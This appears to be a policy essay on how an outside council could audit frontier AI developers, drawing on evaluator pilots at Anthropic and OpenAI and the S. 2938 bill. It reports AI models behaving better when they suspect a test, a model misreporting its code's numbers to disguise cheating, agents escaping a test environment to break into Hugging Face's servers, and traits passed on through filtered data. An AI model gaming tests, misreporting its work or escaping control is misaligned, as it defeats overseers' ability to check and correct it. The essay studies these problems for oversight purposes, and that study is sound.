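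The evidence on how much awareness of a test changes behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

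Hsu and Arnesen studied six models and found that telling a model what a test was for changed its results. Stating the correct objective moved them substantially in one direction, and stating a wrong one moved them in the other. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. These findings are compatible with peralice's result, because the line added to the prompt stated what the benchmark measured.

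Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Most people who discuss evaluation awareness assume the opposite, that models behave better when they suspect a test. A council would therefore need records of real use to compare with the test results, because marking every score down a little would not correct for the problem. Outsiders do not normally have these records.

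Models may also behave differently depending on who is asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. An inspector using a company account might therefore see slightly more cautious behaviour than a customer would.

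Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not expect to be watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples of real use do not help anyone anticipate new problems. Both seem right. A council would probably need samples of real use to find out how models behave now, and artificial tests for what they might do in situations that have not yet arisen.

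Apollo Research (2026) concludes that evaluation awareness is a reason to give outside evaluators deeper access, including white-box access. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it would benefit from the change it recommends, but its own work on o3 supports the conclusion. A council might also need deeper access in its third year than in its first. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, tracked the properties that make AI systems possible to oversee. Their paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

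### Harmless data that passes on a trait

Sometimes even full access to the training data would not reveal what a model learned from it. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 in experiments on what they called subliminal learning. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to owls and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations.

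Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary English. Teacher models told to love a particular animal paraphrased plain sentences about subjects such as microscopes. A second model checked each paraphrase for accuracy, and a filter removed words related to the animal. Fine-tuning on 10,000 of these paraphrases raised a student's preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11, compared with paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The effect was weak for wolves and elephants and not statistically significant for owls. When a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

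If the 10,000 paraphrases averaged a dozen words each, an inspector could read them all in a working day. Each one would be accurate, and the inspector would have no reason to object to any.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. If a student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any text the teacher generates moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. This holds whatever the text is about, so filtering it for meaning doesn't solve the problem.

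A council that could examine the weights would have more evidence. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2026) presents a way to recover a hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. The inspector takes several datasets that the same teacher model generated for different tasks, fine-tunes the same base model on each, and records how the weights change. The trait shows up to about the same degree in all of these changes, while the strength of a skill such as coding varies between them.

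Egan and colleagues define the inconsistency of a direction of change as its variance across the datasets divided by the square of its average. Their method estimates the trait by taking the average change in the weights and suppressing the directions that vary most. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the part of the estimate that points away from the trait accounts for only a small share of the estimate's squared length. That share is at most about the square of the ratio between the trait's inconsistency and that of the most consistent skill. If the trait is ten times as consistent as any skill, the share is at most about 1%. The inspector can then exaggerate the estimated direction in the model and see how its behavior changes. In the experiments, models with a hidden preference for an animal began to mention it in answers to unrelated questions.

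The method always produces some direction, even when there is no trait to find, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening procedure. They tested it on animal preferences in an open model with 7 billion weights. It may not work as well on a frontier model whose training data came from dozens of sources and teachers.

The danger may also be smaller than it first appears. The effect has shown up mainly where teacher and student are copies of the same model, and Egan and colleagues cite two groups who found that it disappears when the model's standing instructions differ between training and testing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The theorem does not settle the matter, because it guarantees only that the student's weights move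 in the right direction, not that they move far enough to change the student's behaviour.

Still, developers often train models on text that earlier models wrote, and a council could fairly easily take the precaution Gisler and colleagues suggest, which is to record which model generated each dataset and test that model directly for unwanted traits. For this kind of data, the right to know its source may be more useful than the right to read it.

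### How long would it take to read the data?

The larger collections are too large for anyone to read in full. Olmo 3's pretraining used roughly 6 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, a token is about three quarters of an English word, so that is about 4.5 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 300 million hours to read them once, or 150,000 years of full-time work at about 2,000 hours a year.

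A council would need more than 800,000 people, reading eight hours a day without a day off, to finish reading in the 45 days that pretraining took. This estimate is rough, because the Olmo team repeated some documents and the rule of thumb does not hold for computer code. But even if it were ten times too high, the reading would take 15,000 person-years. The 100 billion tokens of Olmo 3's second, more selective stage would alone take one person 2,500 working years. Frontier developers' collections are probably larger.

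### What samples and searches can do

The council could instead read a sample, and China's rules already require developers to check samples of their training data. Sampling works well for anything common in the data. If a company declares that a fifth of its data is computer code, the council can check this with a few thousand randomly drawn documents, provided it draws them itself.

Random sampling works badly for anything rare. If a share p of the documents has some fault, a random sample of n documents misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the council needs to sample about 3/p documents for a 95% chance of catching at least one example. If one document in a thousand is faulty, that means about 3,000 documents. At 750 words each, one person could read them in about four weeks.

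Suppose that only 1,000 documents in Olmo 3's whole collection are faulty. If the average document is 1,000 tokens long, the collection holds about 6 billion documents, and the council would need to sample 18 million of them. Reading that sample would take 450 person-years and would most likely turn up a handful of faulty documents.

A computer search of every document is much better than sampling at finding rare things that staff can describe. It could look for a banned source, questions from a safety test, or text that a particular model generated, if the company had labelled it. Staff could also have a language model read everything and flag what looks suspicious. Running a model over a collection generally takes about a third of the computation needed to train a model of the same size on it. A model a tenth the size of the one being inspected would therefore need about 3% of the computation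 used in training, which is expensive but possible.

The council would then have to deal with false alarms. If the reader wrongly flagged 1% of Olmo 3's documents, staff would have 60 million to check. At three minutes each, that would take 1,500 person-years. They could make the reader less sensitive, but it would then miss more real problems.

Sampling and automated search can replace most of the reading, but the council would still need experiments on the model itself, because a search of the training data can miss what the model learns from it. Even a perfect search of the dolphin paraphrases would find no mention of dolphins, and a perfect search of a file of bad financial advice would find only bad financial advice. The council would also need decision records and interviews to learn why staff chose one source over another, or why they kept a training task after someone had complained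 about it.

### How much access, data and computing power?

If a council cannot examine everything, it has to decide what to ask for. Goyal and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt so far to measure how useful different resources are to an auditor. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out a particular audit. They varied the probe's access to a model's internals, the number of queries or transcripts it had, and its size, which they used as a measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

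They tried three tasks. The first was to measure how differently a simple classifier, a model that sorts cases into two groups, treats people with and without some attribute. The second was to catch a developer who responds to an auditor's query with the model's answer to a different input. The third was to detect lies by language models. For the second and third tasks, the scores below give the chance that the probe ranks a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

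| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring unequal treatment | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries, larger probes | More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the smallest probes; more access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Catching swapped answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internals | The score stayed at about 0.50 with only the model's prediction, and rose by about 0.2 with full access |
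| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | Access to one internal layer | The layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average; each further layer added 0.01 or less |

The results suggest that a company and a council could sometimes bargain. A company that refused to show a model's internals could offer more queries instead. For an audit of unequal treatment, the council would lose very little by accepting. For lie detection it would lose more. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the internals scored 0.90, compared with 0.92 for a probe with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 for a probe with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. For swapped answers, the council should refuse the offer, because no number of queries helped a probe that had only the model's predictions.

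The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For lies in which a model deliberately chose a wrong answer, the probe did no better than guessing on two of the language models. More data often lowered the scores on unfamiliar lies slightly, probably because the probe became too specialised. A council would care most about unfamiliar kinds of deception, so the high scores on familiar ones are a poor guide to how often it would succeed.

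The study also covers only part of full insight, because the access it tests is a view of the model's internal activity. Goyal and colleagues did not test what an auditor gains from the training data, checkpoints, documents or conversations with staff, though they suggest others could extend the method to some of these. A council also should not conclude from the lie-detection results that computing power hardly matters, because the probes in that task had at most 30,000 weights in each part, whereas the experiments on o3 involved fine-tuning a large model dozens of times.

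### From access to evidence

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, which makes their work less rigorous. When several companies promised better access in September 2026, the debate shifted to how evaluators would use it. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, discusses how to make sure the results are useful.

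A company can give a council generous access without giving it a basis for a conclusion. A finding needs a definite question, a test that could have come out differently, and some idea of how often the test is wrong. The o3 experiments had all three, since the researchers compared two opposite conditions and first checked their method on models whose tendencies they knew. A council that toured a company's offices for a month and reported no cause for concern would have produced little evidence.

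Too much material can hinder an audit. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving no access, because the auditor can't get anything done either way. He wants auditors to have access mainly to people. An engineer can tell an inspector in ten minutes which of 400 training runs went wrong. But the engineer could also mislead the inspector, so the council would still need the records to check the answer.

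Inspectors would also need to read transcripts carefully. When peralice tested Fable 5.2 on a wider set of tasks, an automatic grader flagged a few attempts as cheating. The model's explanations were so convincing on a first skim of the transcripts that peralice suspected bugs in the grader. In fact the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, which made a real difference to what its solutions did. An inspector with the same transcripts and less time might well have dismissed the flags as false alarms.

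Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. If so, a council would need people who had built pretraining datasets, designed reinforcement learning tasks and studied the internals of large models. Krywko reports that qualified auditors are already hard to find.

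## What happened when AI companies let outside evaluators in?

The closest thing to a trial of full insight began in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let small teams of evaluators work inside the companies. No law required this, and the evaluators can publish their findings but can't order anyone to act on them. Most of the work has barely started, so the pilots are better evidence of what companies will agree to show than of what a council would find.

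### A break-in and two pledges

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

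Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have caught the problem by testing a finished model, because it arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then, a company's own staff may have been using the model for a long time. Apollo adds that much of the risk depends on company procedures that testing the model doesn't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning.

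In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not its rivals followed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes that commitment, then attacks the proposal. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised employee-like access on 12 September. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators.

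### Five conditions for credible access

None of these promises defined employee-like access in detail. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations tried to do so in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for at least the following:

1. Companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. The evaluators should have full editorial control.
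2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact reports only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
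4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and the evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who assess risk for the company, including systems, data, tools, offices and candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data would be an exception.

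The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and several people who run evaluation groups and so stood to gain from the access they requested. The conditions are still a useful standard because the signatories published them before either company announced its terms.

### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff would work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and use internal systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team. Anthropic was working with two other evaluators, the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

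OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November and presented them as part of its voluntary commitments under the White House Accord. According to the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo would study whether models covertly work against their developers. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests had missed. Transluce would judge the quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies activity inside models, would help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like a contractor's.

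The table compares the main terms. Some Anthropic entries come from METR's study of the company between August and October, which began before the six evaluators received their wider access.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Apollo has four months. Transluce has six weeks from early December. METR starts with a single training run. |
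| Staff | Six people | Apollo sends six people. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. |
| What evaluators can see | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's risk team does | Selected models and checkpoints, with training data, test results or monitoring records, depending on the evaluator |
| Interviews | METR interviewed about 15 employees for its earlier study | Apollo can talk to pre-approved employees, but must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
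| Payment | METR took none for its earlier study, though Anthropic let it use its models free of charge | Transluce takes none. OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks. |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information. Its agreement with Apollo rules out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable. |
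| Publication | METR publishes its assessments and controls its conclusions | Apollo will publish two reports. Transluce will publish one, on released models only. Goodfire will publish findings as it works. |
| Disputes | METR could disclose any redactions in its earlier study and whether its findings depended on them | Transluce can appeal to executives and then to a board committee. Apollo can explain publicly how limits affected its work. |

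OpenAI did not give its evaluators what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask to see more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, has defended the programme as giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may be true of the items OpenAI chose, but a council with full insight would decide for itself what to examine.

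Limited access to staff is a particular weakness. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

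Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule is defensible because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong or out of date. But it also gives management a say over whether Apollo can publish what staff tell it, and an evaluator most needs that information when management has made a mistake.

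Both companies also took broader redaction rights than the Forum's letter, which limits redaction to a short list of critical interests. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's study, and under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI can redact intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so evaluators depend on the companies to use these rights sparingly.

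Transluce's team will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish any results about it. The public will therefore learn nothing from Transluce about internal use, the stage at which Apollo says some of the most severe risks may arise. OpenAI must let the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board see the complete findings. This is a safeguard against managers hiding bad results, although the committee is part of the organisation under examination.

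The financial terms are better. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, and METR took none from Anthropic for its study. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic can't threaten METR with the loss of a fee, as Facebook could with PwC, but it can still threaten to withdraw access, which an evaluator may value just as much.

### "One part of one model's training"

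Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about the scope of their pilot within three weeks of announcing it. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published in October, Apollo had set out four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors:

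- training did not reward subversion;
- demanding tests do not bring it out;
- models have never attempted it while in use inside the company;
- the company would detect the reasoning behind it.

In November, OpenAI announced that Apollo would assess essentially these four claims in two stages. For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring records, and conversations with researchers who could provide context.

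In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. The announcement's wording fits either account, because the word "selected" leaves the choice to OpenAI.

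If Meinke is right, Apollo can't do most of what it set out to do. It might learn whether one part of one model's training rewarded subversion, but finding no problem there would not rule out one in another part, or in the next model. To find out whether models had attempted subversion inside the company, Apollo would need records of how employees used them, which training records can't replace. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale also think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding.

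Apollo had said before the complaint that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. It went ahead, presumably because limited access seemed better than none. An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation will often face this choice, and the company knows that. A council with a legal right to the records would be in a stronger position, though it could still have to argue about which records it needed to answer a question.

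The public heard about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. Without it, readers of Apollo's eventual report might have mistaken a narrow assessment for a broad one, much as readers of PwC's reports could have mistaken a check of Facebook's policies for a check of its conduct.

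### The dismissed researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to help them. On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff for allegedly passing confidential material to an outside AI safety group. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

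The researchers denied wrongdoing in a four-page letter on 8 October. Forlini (2026) gives each person's account in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

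Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not give specific reasons in public or link its decision to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details, including the employees' own privacy. But even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so the safest course is to say as little as possible.

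The letter expressed fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the four evaluators it announced in November. The access was much narrower than Altman had promised, but OpenAI could have limited it for other reasons, such as security.

The Forum's conditions would not have helped the three researchers. The conditions call for candid conversations with staff, but they protect only evaluators from retaliation. A council would need a rule allowing employees to answer its questions fully and a record of what each employee had permission to share. The record would also protect the company by letting it show that someone had gone beyond that permission.

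### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far of what outside evaluators can learn from access. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development. This matters for oversight because models that help build their successors could leave outsiders less and less time to react.

METR's work at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but the evaluators neither asked for nor received permission to try them. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave METR more than the evaluators had expected.

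Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounted only for the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

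When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two explanations METR offered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

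METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October, with a lot of uncertainty, and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which was sensible because a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same training run.

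Public data alone might have been enough to produce a rough version of the benchmark estimate. Access made a clearer difference when METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's own August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

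The public statement was not false, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this. A council could be very useful just by comparing what a company publishes with what it says internally, which takes far less work than reading training data.

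Two smaller exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. In 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, later sent one person each to do the same at OpenAI. Both exercises had definite questions and a clear sign of success, which probably helped such small teams find something quickly.

### Conclusions without the evidence

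METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was having evaluators share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks of its models, but in this case the public mostly received the conclusions.

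Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. This argument is serious, because if the acceleration is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would make matters worse. It also suits a company that wants to protect its lead, and only someone who has seen the redacted passages can judge how much each motive mattered.

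Redaction does not always do this much damage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies and involved no important redactions. It assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The difference may be due to the subject, since a company can discuss its safeguards without revealing how it trains better models, but can hardly explain why its research has sped up without revealing this. If so, a council would find it hardest to publish evidence about the training methods that full insight is supposed to cover.

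### How much would legal powers change?

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges doubts that METR is independent or has enough staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges is right about authority, but that doesn't make the evaluators useless, since METR published an uncomfortable finding about Anthropic's risk report and Anthropic did not stop it.

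The pilots can't show how a company with something serious to hide would treat inspectors, because it could decline to take part or offer only a harmless part of its work. The friction at OpenAI is more informative than the cooperation at Anthropic. OpenAI invited its evaluators, chose their subjects and had good reason to want the pilot to look good, yet it was soon in a public argument about scope. A company would have at least as much reason to interpret a council's requests narrowly. Legal powers would let the council insist, or ask a court to decide, but the company would still have a motive to limit what the council sees.

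Legal powers could also make some information harder to get. METR relied on researchers who were willing to explain what internal figures meant and how uncertain those figures were. Employees might be more guarded with an inspector who could halt their training run, and the company's lawyers might want to sit in on interviews. Nobody can measure this effect in a pilot whose evaluators have no power over the company.

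For the same reason, we can't tell from the pilots whether better information leads to better decisions. EconoTimes reported that by early December, Anthropic had postponed its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027 and introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers could use newly trained frontier models. Anthropic took these steps after METR's report, but the timing doesn't show that METR caused them, since Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September.

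Timing would be a problem for any council. METR published its doubts about the mid-July models on 5 November, about 16 weeks later. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in 32. METR's staff knew some of the facts earlier, and a council with the power to act could have used them before publication, but it would still have needed time to collect and interpret them.

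Security would be another problem for a central council. METR disclosed two notable incidents from earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The council would hold the secrets of several companies at once, so it would be a much more attractive target.

The number of investigators a council would need looks manageable. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks. If a council examined six questions of similar difficulty at each of five companies every year, it would need about 18 investigators. This estimate is optimistic, because METR had experienced staff, a cooperative company and a question it could answer without running experiments on the models. But even a regulator with five times as many people would be small, and finding that many qualified investigators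 would probably be harder than paying them.

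## What legal powers would a council need, and who has them now?

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI had no legal right to see anything, so the companies set the terms of access. To set its own terms, a council would need the power to demand material and punish companies that refuse. It would also need the power to stop a release or a training run to act on what it found. Several governments have some of these powers, but mostly over finished models.

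### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill, is the proposal that comes closest to full insight. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, which already oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, and require developers to take part.

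The bill covers any system whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights and roughly 6 trillion tokens, therefore took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the bill would cover it only if it had used nearly 90 times as many. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, so the threshold could not be updated quickly if companies changed how they train.

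On request, a developer would have to hand over its code, training data, weights and detailed information about the system's training and architecture, which is a large part of full insight. The list leaves out board minutes, approval emails and interviews with staff, unless the department could argue that the bill's reference to "other aspects" of the system covers them. METR learned a lot from interviews at Anthropic, so this would be a real gap.

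Under the bill, a developer that withheld material could not deploy the system and would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a year of minimum fines would be about 0.7% of revenue. The deployment ban would probably worry the company more, because it would stop all sales of the new model.

A developer would comply with the ban by taking part in the tests and handing over what the department asked for. The bill sets no pass mark, and no clause lets the Secretary refuse a model that does badly in the tests. Critics and supporters have both described the ban as stronger than this. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* describes it as requiring "testing and approval before deployment", and quotes Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the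 future of AI".

Ball still has a point, because the bill also sets no deadline for finishing the tests and no limit on the number of requests. An official who wanted to delay a release could keep asking for more information. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) similarly concludes that although the bill gives the department no formal regulatory role, a duty to provide information, backed by a penalty, amounts to regulation in practice. A council would be better off with an explicit power to refuse, a deadline and a right of appeal than with a veto exercised through requests for information.

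The bill is weaker on training itself. It defines deployment as providing access to the system outside the developer's custody, so a company could use a model internally indefinitely without triggering the ban. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment, and under the bill OpenAI would not have needed permission to run them there. MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, supports the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but criticises it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use.

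The bill's wording may give the department slightly more power than MIRI suggests. It counts anyone who takes "steps to initiate a training run" as a developer, and developers must answer requests, so the department might argue that it could ask questions during training. A company would reply that the bill covers only a system that "was trained" above the threshold, which implies that the training is over. In any case, developers would not have to announce a run, so officials might not know about it.

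Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The programme would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill provides no new money, although experiments like those on o3 need a lot of computing power.

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. A year later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote and that the Speaker of the House had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before the November elections. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Its contents may survive in a longer draft from the Office of Senator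 Blackburn, which includes a title with the same section headings.

### From notification to approval

S. 2938 would let officials ask for information but would not give them a way to know when to ask. Notification, the first step on the ladder Belfield describes, would solve that problem with little effort.

At the next step, a company submits a risk assessment before training. It would set out the capabilities and risks the company expects, its security measures and its testing plans, and outside assessors might comment on it. Belfield compares this to the safety case an operator must make for a nuclear power plant. The comparison is only partly helpful, because engineers can calculate fairly well how a reactor will behave before anyone builds it, while AI developers often don't know what a model has learned even after training. An honest risk assessment for a training run would therefore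 have to be mostly about procedure, stating which checkpoints the company will test, what result would make it stop, and who would make that decision.

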